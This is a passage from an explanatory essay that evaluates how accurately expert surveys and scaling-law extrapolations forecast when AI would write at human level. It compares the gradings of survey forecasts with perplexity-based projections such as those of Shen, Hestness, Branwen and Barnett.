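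The 2059 date is a recalculation by Zhang and colleagues. Each person's fitted curve is defined by its shape, which governs how the probability is spread over the years, and its scale, which stretches the curve along the time axis. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve using the panel's median shape and median scale. The two may come from different respondents, so the curve need not match anybody's forecast. But a few extreme answers can't move it much, and they cite evidence that the method is more accurate.

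The choice of method can change a forecast more than any real change of opinion. For AI beating professional testers at every Atari game, the same 2016 answers yield a date of about 2025 with the first team's method and late 2033 with the second's.

The essayist Scott Alexander published the other grading in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), along with the 2022 panel's dates. The dates he gives for the 2016 panel match Levermore's.

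| Task | 2016, averaged curves (Grace and colleagues) | 2016, direct 50% answers (Levermore) | 2022 (Alexander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 |
| New York Times bestseller | 2049 | 2046 | 2032 |
| Factual questions, short answer | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 |
| Factual questions, open-ended | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 |

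The 2019 panel put the bestseller at 2034, while the matching figure for 2016 was 2059. Zhang and colleagues pooled both sets of answers in the same way, so the dates are comparable, and the forecast moved 25 years closer in a little over three years. They had only about 36 answers per task and found no statistically significant change for the bestseller, though they suggest that the shift may be a response to early language models. That a 25-year shift could be due to chance suggests that the early dates for fiction were imprecise.

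The much larger 2023 survey gives firmer evidence of a change. Among respondents who named years, the bestseller forecast moved about six years closer between 2022 and 2023, more than the forecast for any other task in both surveys. Grace and colleagues put the uncertainty range at 2.4 to 9.7 years. The essay forecast moved by only about one year, and its range includes no change.

### The two gradings

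Patrick Levermore, of the research group Rethink Priorities, assessed all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the first survey. Since "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, he compared what AI had publicly achieved by then with the chances the panel had given of each task being feasible within five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved ten tasks and estimated that the panel had expected about nine. He was not very sure of his count and gave it a 90% range of 7 to 15.

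The panel's Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. AI achieved ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, about the same as the panel. This is a harsh comparison because nobody in 2016 knew how many tasks AI would achieve.

The panel had some idea of which tasks were easier. When Levermore reassigned its forecasts to tasks at random, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. He tried only one random arrangement, but the average over all possible arrangements of his figures is about 0.27, still clearly worse than the panel's score. However, the panel's probabilities were too low overall, and some were far too low, which cancelled the gain from knowing which tasks were easier.

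Levermore's first result was 0.19, but he revised it after changing his mind about two tasks. He reclassified beating the best players at the video game Starcraft as not met. The panel had given that task about a 50% chance, so its score was the same either way. The entire change came from reclassifying the other task, explaining a machine's choice of moves in a computer game, as met. That one debatable judgment determined whether the panel looked better than the constant forecast or only equal to it.

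He also rounded the panel's probabilities down, so a task given a 10% chance by year three and 50% by year ten counted as 10%. Levermore thought this unfair to the experts, but it makes little difference to the score. Interpolating linearly between the panel's three points to get the value at five and a half years gives a score of about 0.22.

He also tested whether the panel was too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Multiplying all its waiting times by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 a score of 0.29. Both are worse than the actual score, so the panel had no large bias across the whole list.

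Alexander counted 11 tasks as met by 2023: Levermore's ten and the school essay. Their agreement is reassuring, but they had compared notes, so their verdicts aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues were much stricter, counting only two tasks as met by January 2022: winning at poker and beating the Atari testers. Alexander and Levermore both rejected the Atari result.

Alexander judged the 2016 panel's forecasts "just right". He counted six tasks that came earlier than the panel's median date and six that came later or were overdue. His table actually shows eight that were late or overdue, but three of those were late by a year or less. Only one task fell outside the range between the panel's 10% and 90% years. The panel had been 90% sure that AI would already have beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, but it had not. Alexander calls this a 90% range, but a range from 10% to 90%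 should contain the outcome only 80% of the time. One miss among so many settled tasks suggests that the panel was, if anything, underconfident.

The 2022 panel did far worse in his grading. All nine tasks he marked as met were achieved before the panel's median date, and eight were achieved before the year by which the panel gave them even a 10% chance.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the survey went out. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and AI had learned to group unfamiliar images and to write simple sorting programs in 2021. Grace's team kept these tasks so the list would match the one from 2016. A few respondents answered zero years, but the median answer was three years for the image and sorting tasks and five for poker.

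According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT could do another five of the tasks. It came out less than four months after the survey closed, and the panel had expected those tasks to take between four and ten years. That is a serious failure, though the five errors are closer to a single mistake because they all came from failing to foresee ChatGPT.

### The writing tasks on their own

The overall score covers physical tasks, such as folding laundry and running foot races, as well as writing essays and answering questions. The tasks below are the written-language ones that Alexander marked as met, with his dates and both panels' median forecasts.

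| Task | Met | 2016 median | Arrival against forecast | 2022 median | Arrival against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, short answer | 2022 | 2021 | 1 year late | 2026–27 | 4–5 years early |
| Factual questions, open-ended | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years early | 2027 | 5 years early |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years early | 2032 | 10 years early |
| Explaining moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years early | 2031 | 9 years early |
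| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | On time | 2025 | 2 years early |

The 2016 panel expected three of the five tasks to take ten years, and AI could do them four years sooner than that. AI could write a simple sorting program, which is also a kind of text, five years earlier than forecast. The essay forecast was exactly right only when counting just the respondents who named years. By the dates that Grace and colleagues calculated from the whole panel, AI could do all five tasks early, by about three years on average.

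The date when AI met the essay standard is uncertain. Levermore did not think it had done so by February 2023, because he knew of no machine essay that had earned high marks, and a teacher who marked two essays by ChatGPT had found them below average. The evidence on school essays supports, with low confidence, a date of 2025 at the latest. If 2025 is right, the forecast of 2023 was two years too early and the forecast of 2026 was one year too late. Both are good forecasts for something seven to ten years away, and hitting the exact year would not be a good reason to prefer one method.

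Levermore's figures also allow a separate Brier score for writing. Eight of the 32 tasks end in written English: the five in the table, the bestseller, and two kinds of translation. Under his rules and verdicts, the panel scored 0.34 on those eight and 0.17 on the other 24. The experts would have scored better on writing by answering 50% every time. Three tasks (the open-ended questions, the unsettled ones and the game moves) account for nearly all of the writing score. The panel thought these were unlikely to be achieved so soon, but Levermore judged that they had been. Eight tasks is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with his impression that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

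The panel gave AI a roughly even chance of beating the best Starcraft players, of beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and of folding laundry. It gave AI about an 80% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players. Levermore judged that AI had done none of the four. These failures offset the text tasks that AI did earlier than the panel expected, so the panel was close on the total number of tasks but wrong about which ones AI would do. A reader who saw only the total might trust the panel's dates for writing much more than its record on writing justifies.

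Part of the contrast may reflect effort rather than difficulty. Companies spent heavily on language models, while Zhang and colleagues note that academic groups with little computing power won the Angry Birds contest in most years. A well-funded lab might have managed the task, in which case it was feasible by the survey's definition and the panel was right. Both graders counted only what AI had publicly done, so their method penalises forecasts about tasks that no well-funded group attempted. The text tasks that AI achieved early don't have this problem, because a public achievement shows that a task was feasible.

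The bestseller forecast can't yet be scored the same way. The 2016 respondents who named years gave a bestseller a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2046 and 90% by 2066. As they expected, there is no established case in 2026. Later panels moved the median to the early 2030s, and if they are right, the first panel's median will have been more than ten years too late.

### Did the experts just name the same distance each time?

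Alexander doubts that the experts worked out dates at all. He draws on Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years in the future. In Alexander's milder version, a researcher picks a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a hard but not hopeless problem, and picks the same one whatever the year. If the event comes in 2023, the answer "about seven years" makes a 2016 panel look brilliant and a 2022 panel look foolish.

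The typical forecast date moved three years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Every date would have moved six years later if experts had kept predicting the same waiting time, so Alexander concludes that the truth is about halfway between a fixed waiting time and a fixed date.

His tables support the idea less than that suggests. The 2016 panel put the typical task ten years away, and the 2022 panel put it only five years away. He writes that both panels put the hardest tasks about 50 years away, but the longest median wait in his 2022 table is 15 years. The expected wait for a bestseller fell from 30 years to ten, and for an essay from seven years to three. Only some tasks fit the idea well. Both panels put answering questions with no settled answer ten years away, and answering short factual questions about five years away.

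In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast dates for the 32 repeated tasks were one year earlier on average than in the 2022 survey. The surveys were more than a year apart, so the dates would have moved more than a year later if the expected waiting times had stayed the same. Researchers had seen ChatGPT by the 2023 survey and evidently took some account of it.

The tables show that respondents strongly favored round numbers. In 2016, the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In 2022, it was exactly five years for 16 of them and shorter for only six. People who think in five-year steps cannot foresee something four months away. But rounding does not fully excuse the 2022 panel. Respondents could also express doubt through their 10% year, and eight of Alexander's nine events came before that too, so the panel was overconfident as well as imprecise.

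**Question framing** helps explain why the first panel looked so good. People who name years give earlier dates than those who give probabilities, and for writing the earlier dates happened to be closer to the truth. Framing cannot explain why the second panel did worse, since both panels had the same questions in the same two wordings. The effect of framing can be very large. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues treat this as evidence that even the panel's average answer may not be a reliable guide.

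Inattention is a more plausible cause. A careful respondent who followed poker news would not have predicted that a victory from 2019 was still five years away. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey about the future would leave out things that had already happened, and so concluded that they had misunderstood the task. Alexander replies that they gave similar waiting times for tasks that ChatGPT was about to achieve, which AI had not yet done. Carelessness seems to have been uncommon, though. In 2022, the researchers discarded fewer than 2% of the answers on dates for giving an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date, which is impossible. Giving up was more common. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023, when everyone was offered $50 or an equivalent reward.

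**A changed sample** probably explains little. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, but both groups came from the same conferences and replied at similar rates. The 2023 survey added four more venues, and the dates given by people from NeurIPS and ICML differed by less than a year from those given by people from the new venues, for both the essay and the bestseller. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part in such surveys. That would make the dates too early, but the dates for writing were too late.

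Asking the same people twice is the best way to rule out a change of sample. Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again in 2019 and could match 41 of them on the milestones. Overall, their forecasts had not changed significantly. Those who named years predicted somewhat longer waits than before, which is surprising for people watching the field speed up. However, the 2019 wording required a milestone to be publicly achieved, which takes longer than becoming feasible, and every task had fewer than ten pairs of answers to compare.

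Lenient grading affects the verdict on both panels. Alexander's judges were generous in deciding that the first version of ChatGPT could answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access. If a stricter judge dated the three question-answering tasks to 2025, two of the 2016 panel's three dates would be only a year too late, and the 2022 panel would be off by at most two years on both kinds of factual question. The 2016 panel's lead in accuracy would shrink a great deal but not disappear, because the 2022 panel would still be seven years off on questions with no settled answer, and its error on poker would not change.

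The explanation that fits most of this evidence is that many respondents were forecasting tasks outside their own specialty. Conference authors work on vision, robotics, theory and other areas, and the surveys assigned tasks at random, so a robotics researcher might have had to predict when AI would write a good history essay. That researcher would probably give a round number and might not know what language models could already do in 2022. The surveys recorded the area of AI each respondent had worked in longest, and the 2023 team has published its anonymised data, so researchers should be able to check whether language specialists made more accurate predictions.

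A 2022 survey of language researchers received 327 responses from a target group of 6,323. Grace and colleagues cite its finding that 36% of respondents thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That opinion about risk can't be scored here because it specifies no writing standard or arrival date. The four large surveys drew their respondents from AI publications rather than from schools or publishing. They may have known how quickly the technology was improving, but a history teacher would have known better what earns a high mark, and an editor would have known better what makes a novel good enough to sell.

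## Extrapolating prediction error to human-level text

Some forecasters extend the trend in prediction error to the value at which they assume a model would write like a person, and forecast the date when the trend reaches it. Between 2017 and 2021, three such forecasts gave dates from 2022 to 2038, and a fourth project estimated how much data and how large a model human-level writing would require. The assumed value affected these forecasts more than anything else, but it had the least evidence behind it.

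### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how unpredictable a source of text is. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a 50% outcome and two bits for a 25% outcome. Entropy is the average surprise for someone who knows the true probabilities:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose that people who write "The ferry left the" go on to write "harbour" half the time, "dock" a quarter of the time and "island" a quarter of the time. The entropy of the next word is 1.5 bits. Now suppose a model gives "harbour" 25%, "dock" 25% and "island" 50%. Its average surprise at what people actually write is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. This is the model's cross-entropy. The extra 0.25 bits, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price of having the wrong probabilities. In general:

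cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

Training can reduce only the divergence. A perfect model would still be left with the entropy, because writers make choices that nobody can foresee.

Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. The model above has a perplexity of 3.4, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely words, while a perfect model would have a perplexity of 2.8. Many researchers use natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Researchers also report the loss per character, per word or per token, depending on the model. Mistakes in converting between these units affect several of the forecasts.

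In 1951, Claude Shannon estimated that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The next letter becomes less uncertain as more of the preceding text is known, and the entropy is the limit that this uncertainty approaches. Shannon had people guess the next letter after seeing 100 characters and calculated the bounds from their guesses.

At 0.648 bits per character and an average word length of 5.5 characters, a word carries 3.56 bits, which gives a perplexity per word of 2^3.56, or 11.8. Because the conversion is exponential, small differences in the inputs produce large differences in perplexity. Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character gives perplexities from 10 to 142, and counting the space as one more character per word would raise 11.8 to 18.5.

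### A threshold from readers' ratings

Unlike the later forecasters, Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) asked readers to judge the models' writing. For *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*, they trained 24 models, from simple word-counting programs to neural networks, on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large collection of newspaper sentences. They then gave every model the first eight words of 400 other sentences from the collection and had it finish each sentence by always choosing the most probable next word. The readers, 288 people recruited online, rated the machine endings and the original ones on a four-point scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human".

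A model's score was the number of its sentences rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly unhuman. The weakest model, with a perplexity of 303, scored 0.11, and the best, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51. The original sentences scored 7.95. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the scores and extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12. They concluded that language models needed another 10 to 20 years of research, which would take until 2027 to 2037.

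The curve fitted the 24 models well, but none of them had a perplexity below 33, and a cubic curve can bend sharply outside the range of its data. Scores were also rather scattered among the models nearest the target. One with a perplexity of 35.9 scored 1.54, lower than five models that predicted the text less accurately.

Shen and colleagues noted that their estimate of 12 was consistent with the 11.8 from Shannon's estimate. This agreement is weak support, because 11.8 is the low end of a range that runs to 142, and their better models already scored below 142. The projected date has even less support. Their charts mark the year researchers first used each kind of model, but the paper gives no formula for converting the remaining gap into years.

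### Power laws

A team at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how quickly error falls as training data grows. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained word-predicting models on between 0.1% and 40% of the same newspaper collection, searching for the best model size at each step. The error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

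Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant, and β was about −0.066. At that exponent, doubling the data cuts the error by only 4.5%, and halving the error takes about 36,000 times as much data. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. The team expected the curve to flatten eventually, because error cannot fall below the entropy of the text, but it had not yet done so for their real-world models.

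With a power law, a forecaster can estimate the amount of data needed to reach a target instead of the "years of research". The Baidu researchers did this two years later in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019). Their target for word models, taken from Shannon's estimate, was 2.48 nats per word, which is again a perplexity of 12. The best models were at 3.37 nats, 1.36 times the target. Raising 1.36 to the power of 1/0.066 shows that reaching the target would take about 100 times more data. Model size grows as data to the power of 0.68, so the model would have to be 23 times larger.

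The same calculation was done for models that predict one character at a time. Their error had to fall from 1.30 to 0.70 bits, which required 971 times more data and a model 456 times larger. Both targets are attributed to Shannon's paper and describe roughly the same accuracy, yet the character target requires about ten times as much growth in data as the word target. The data requirement is this sensitive to the target largely because the exponent is small. Lowering the word target by 10% would raise its data requirement from 100 times to about 500 times.

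Hestness and colleagues gave no date for human-level text. They projected models of 24 billion and 146 billion parameters, and estimated that one pass through the data on a single chip would take 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. With 2,048 chips and a more efficient design, the word model would need about a week per pass. A reader in 2019 could have concluded from these figures either that human-level text was decades away or that it required only a large budget.

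### GPT-3 and a human error half as large

In 2020, OpenAI fitted a power law to training compute, the total number of calculations used in training:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.73 nats per token. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen (2020) used the formula to estimate how far GPT-3 was from human level. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, which put humans at 0.86 nats per token, and calculated that reaching that loss would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

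Branwen estimated the date in two ways. The compute used by the largest AI projects had been doubling every 3.4 months, and if that continued, a model of this size would arrive in 2027. His second estimate used the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which had been halving every 16 months. At that rate, a project that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would cost $1 billion in 2038. He prefaced the calculation with "If we irresponsibly extrapolate" and remarked that most people expected the compute trend to break down soon.

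The guess that GPT-3 made twice the human error was even less reliable than the compute trend. Branwen could find only one benchmark, LAMBADA, with figures for people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It tests whether a model can guess a single word that depends on a long passage. OpenAI had put human perplexity on it at 1 to 2 without giving a source. GPT-3 scored 3.0, but 1.92 when it saw a few examples first, which is within the human range. Without examples, GPT-3's loss on LAMBADA was also about half of GPT-2's, so one generation of models had halved the error, while Branwen's formula required two million times more compute for the next halving.

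Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's general prediction loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter.

In an online discussion that year, *Where is human level on text prediction*, participants could not agree whether GPT-3 was above or below human level. One of them converted its loss of 1.73 nats per token to 0.62 bits per character, assuming about four characters per token. Branwen's essay puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model with a lower loss could replace people in any writing job. By that conversion, GPT-3 had already passed human level in 2020, but by Branwen's other estimate it needed two million times more compute to get there.

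The same conversion turns Branwen's target of 0.86 nats into 0.31 bits per character, half the lowest figure in Shannon's range. If Shannon was roughly right, the target is below the entropy of English and no model could reach it. The formula gave a finite answer only because it has no term for entropy, so its predicted loss falls towards zero.

### A straight line through the records

In 2021 the forecaster Matthew Barnett plotted error against time instead of compute. He took record results from Papers With Code, a website where researchers submitted benchmark scores, and used only benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and a result from 2020 or later. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line and found when it would cross 0.6 bits per character, the bottom of Shannon's range.

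The median of these dates was 18 June 2022 and the mean was 23 December 2024. The dates for some benchmarks were less than a year away, while the date for the character-level version of the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text, was 2034. Barnett summarized the result as a human-level language model in the mid-2020s, with substantial uncertainty, but said this was not his own considered view.

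To check his results, he refitted each line with one data point every 14 days instead of one per record, so that long periods without progress counted for more. He also tried finishing values from 0.4 to 0.8 bits, which moved the dates by a few years at most. He warned that the website's records were incomplete and that some models had used extra training data. He also warned that he had not estimated each benchmark's entropy separately and that a straight line might be the wrong shape.

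A straight-line extrapolation probably gives dates that are too early. If compute grows exponentially, a power law produces a slow exponential decline in error, which looks almost straight over a few years. But a straight line eventually reaches zero error, which would require a model to predict every word with certainty. The real curve has to flatten as it approaches the entropy of the text, and Barnett's finishing values were all close to that entropy.

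Barnett preferred perplexity to other benchmarks because a model can't easily cheat on it and can get a very good score only by modelling English very well. He also cited evidence that human judges found chatbots with lower perplexity more sensible in conversation. This suggests that writing improves as perplexity falls, but it doesn't show at what perplexity the writing becomes human-level.

### People are poor at predicting text

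"Human-level perplexity" can mean three different things: the entropy of human text, which only a perfect predictor reaches; the perplexity people achieve when predicting text; or the perplexity a model needs before its writing passes for a person's. Forecasts based on Shannon's estimate used a figure for entropy as the standard for writing, which makes them less reliable because the three values are not close together.

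In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had sixty people guess each token in passages of web text before seeing it. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, so unfamiliar word fragments may explain part of it.

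Perplexity is harder to measure in people, since nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, 54 participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the participants' perplexity from these answers, tested language models the same way, and found that the participants did worse than the smallest GPT-2.

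This second result is less secure. It covers only 120 places in the text, participants had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. The method also penalizes overconfidence heavily, so some of the measured gap reflects difficulty with probabilities rather than with language. The simple guessing game avoids the problems with probabilities, and it also found that models predicted better than people. Shlegeris and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result, in which an ensemble of 50 people correctly guessed 28% of the words in a podcast transcript and GPT-2 guessed 36%.

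Predicting text is a different task from writing it, because a writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence, while a predictor has to give the right probability to every way another writer might continue it. Prediction error therefore depends partly on knowledge that readers hardly care about, such as how common a rare surname is. By 2019 even small models were better than people at prediction, yet GPT-2 still became incoherent after a few paragraphs. A forecaster who had measured people's perplexity correctly and used it as the threshold for human-level writing would have forecast it too early.

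This objection applies less to the figure of 12 from Shen and colleagues, because it came from ratings of machine-written sentences. Shlegeris and colleagues still reject it, mainly because it lies so far outside the data, and results from later models suggest that it was too strict. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, yet lay readers could barely tell its short articles from human ones. The comparison is rough because the Penn Treebank is a different text collection.

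The choice of text collection can reverse the ranking of models by perplexity. GPT-2 scored about 42 on the newspaper collection that Shen and colleagues used, worse than the 33.6 of their best model, which, unlike GPT-2, had trained on that collection. The collection also shuffles its sentences, which removes the longer context that GPT-2 could have used. Yet GPT-2 could write whole paragraphs, whereas one of the 2017 models continued the opening "Wednesday was the first day at school for" with "the school's president". A forecaster who relied on this benchmark would have concluded that machine writing had got worse.

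### Counting the tokens a judge needs

Barnett returned to the problem with a colleague at Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model from a human. This replaced the earlier question of when a model's error would reach a human value. They called this amount of text k-performance. A model passes for human at a task if the judge needs more text than the task involves. For example, if a chess grandmaster needed 250 moves to recognise a program, almost every game would end before the grandmaster could tell.

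The calculation starts with an ideal judge, who knows exactly how probable each token would be from a human and from the model. The judge begins at even odds and, after each token, multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the token's evidence in nats, which adds up as the judge reads.

A judge who wants to be 90% sure stops when the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which takes 2.20 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). The judge is then right 90% of the time, so the average evidence in favour of the truth is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. The average evidence per token is the model's divergence from human text, which is its loss minus the entropy of that text. If this gap is 0.25 nats per token, an ideal judge needs 1.76 / 0.25, or about 7 tokens.

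Real readers are much slower than an ideal judge because they do not know the probabilities and miss most of the clues. To account for this, Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a constant they call the slowdown. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal one needs about 350 tokens, or roughly 260 words.

To turn this into a forecast, they need to know how the gap shrinks as models grow. They took this from a scaling law that the AI company DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla:

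L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which represents the entropy of the text. The other two terms are the gap, and they shrink as the model and its training data grow. The loss can never fall below E, which corrects the fault in Branwen's formula. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, DeepMind's fitted constants give a gap of about 0.25 nats. Halving the gap doubles the number of tokens a judge needs and takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

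The slowdown greatly affects the result. The table shows the method's results for a 1,000-token school essay, starting from Chinchilla and requiring 90% confidence.

| Assumed slowdown | Tokens the judge needs to recognise Chinchilla | Extra compute before the essay passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | About 30 million times |
| 50 | 350 | About 900 times |
| 250 | 1,760 | None |

A model from 2022 could already write an essay that passes for human, or such an essay could be out of reach for decades, depending on this number. All three values lie within the range that Barnett and Besiroglu considered plausible. They averaged guesses from Epoch staff, which gave a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 289.

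Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would then compare the number of words revealed with the number an ideal judge would need. They had not run the experiment when they published, and wrote that the method had not yet been tested empirically. No measurement of the slowdown appears to have been published since.

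The detection test on GPT-3's articles gives a crude lower bound on the slowdown. If GPT-3's gap was at least 0.25 nats per token, each 200-word article, or about 270 tokens, contained at least 67 nats of evidence. That is 38 times what an ideal judge needs for 90% confidence. Lay readers were right only 52% of the time, so their slowdown must have been well above 38. Practised readers have done far better on the same articles, so the slowdown probably varies between readers.

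The method makes other assumptions that may fail. It extends the scaling law far beyond the models that DeepMind trained. It treats the statistics of language as the same throughout a text, although a novel's last chapter can depend on its first. It also assumes that a model indistinguishable from a skilled person must be as skilled. That is reasonable, but a model can also be as skilled without being indistinguishable, just as a chess program can play brilliantly in a style no one would mistake for a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present their compute figures as a soft upper limit.

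Another problem is that the loss measures how improbable human text is under the model, but readers of machine text react to how improbable its words would be from a human, and the two can differ greatly. A model that is perfect except that it produces a nonsense word 1% of the time would have a loss only 0.01 nats per token higher than a perfect model's. With a slowdown of 50, the method predicts that a reader would need nearly 9,000 tokens to detect this model, but a nonsense word would turn up after about 100 tokens and anyone would notice it. In a milder example from Branwen, choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss, although no reader could miss the mistake.

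The calculation also assumes that a model writes by sampling from its predictions of human text, but developers deliberately move modern chatbots' writing away from typical human text by training them further on people's ratings. A chatbot can therefore become both easier to recognise as AI and more pleasant to read, and its original prediction loss is little help in forecasting either.

For long texts, the method gives implausibly high costs. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* applies similar reasoning to scientific papers that have to survive peer review, and estimates that training a large enough model under Chinchilla's scaling law would cost about 200 years of global GDP. The essay concludes that the first AI with general human abilities will almost certainly not be just a bigger GPT. That conclusion is sensible, because the estimate covers only the cost of imitating human text ever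 more exactly, and developers can use other approaches.

### How accurate the forecasts were

| Forecast | Finishing value | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (2017) | Perplexity of 12 per word | 2027–2037 | At least 7 years late for lay readers |
| Hestness and colleagues (2019) | 2.48 nats per word, or 0.70 bits per character | None | Model size of the right order |
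| Branwen (2020) | 0.86 nats per token | 2027 or 2038 | Not yet due, but the compute trend behind 2027 failed |
| Barnett (2021) | 0.6 bits per character | Median June 2022, mean December 2024 | Mean 3 months early for conversation |
| Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) | Enough tokens to outlast a judge | None for a writing task | Untested |

The forecast by Shen and colleagues is the easiest to assess because it specified the readers, who were ordinary people, and the task, which was to judge the second half of a newspaper sentence. GPT-3 came close to fooling such readers with whole articles in 2020, seven years before the start of the forecast range. The 2017 raters had no practice at recognising machine text. The range may yet prove right for readers who do, since they could still recognise machine-written articles in early 2025.

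A year before GPT-3, Hestness and colleagues used results from older kinds of network to project that a model would need 24 to 146 billion parameters to reach a perplexity of 12. GPT-3 had 175 billion, but it had not been shown to reach that perplexity. The projected size was about right for a different result, producing text that lay readers could not recognise as machine-written.

Branwen's 2027 date depended on compute doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train, and by early 2023 the largest training run had reached about 10²⁵, according to Barnett and Besiroglu. That is roughly 30 times as much in under three years, whereas the trend implied about 800 times as much. At the slower pace, the 2.2-million-fold increase would arrive around 2032. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute conversations in March 2025, after a far smaller increase in compute. Both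 of Branwen's dates were therefore too late if "human-level" means short texts or short conversations, but if it means replacing people in any kind of writing job, it is not yet known whether they are right.

Barnett's 2021 forecast gave the most accurate date, but it deserves less credit than that suggests. Although his mean was three months before GPT-4.5's result, his median was almost three years before it, and lay readers already had trouble telling GPT-3's articles from human-written ones when he made the forecast. His method also contained two errors. The straight line ignored diminishing returns, which made the dates too early. The endpoint he chose required near-perfect prediction, which short human-like text does not need, so it made the dates too late. Nothing in the method ensured that these errors would roughly cancel, so the result gives little reason to trust the method for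 other milestones.

These few extrapolations are unlikely to be a fair sample because, as with the 1995 chess forecast, people remember the ones that came true. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 retrospective, describes researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 and soon claimed to have predicted it all along. In 2020, Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would appear. By that December, he wrote, almost no researcher would say publicly what the next, larger models would be able to do.

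Results can also be selected from within a single forecast. Barnett used two ways of fitting the line and five finishing values, which gave ten possible dates for each benchmark, and the dates differed by more than a decade between benchmarks. He reported this spread, but someone who now quotes only "mid-2020s" leaves out the benchmark that gave 2034.

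## Comparing both on the same questions

The expert surveys and most of the extrapolations forecast different things, so their records don't directly show which method is more accurate. Benchmark scores allow a closer comparison, because people have forecast the best score any model would reach by a set date, and in some cases there was also a trend to extrapolate. These benchmarks mostly test mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so they are only indirect evidence about writing.

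### From compute to a test score

A scaling law gives a model's loss, and a forecaster needs a second step to turn the loss into a score. The forecaster plots existing models' scores against their losses, fits a curve, and reads off the score at the loss expected of a future model. The usual choice is an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), because a score cannot exceed 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

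Here x is a measure of progress, such as the logarithm of training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose one model scores 10% and another with ten times the compute scores 20%. A straight line adds ten points for each further tenfold increase, giving 30%, 40% and 50%. The S-curve multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25 each time, giving 36%, 56% and 74%. Both curves fit the two tested models, but they are 24 points apart after three more tenfold increases.

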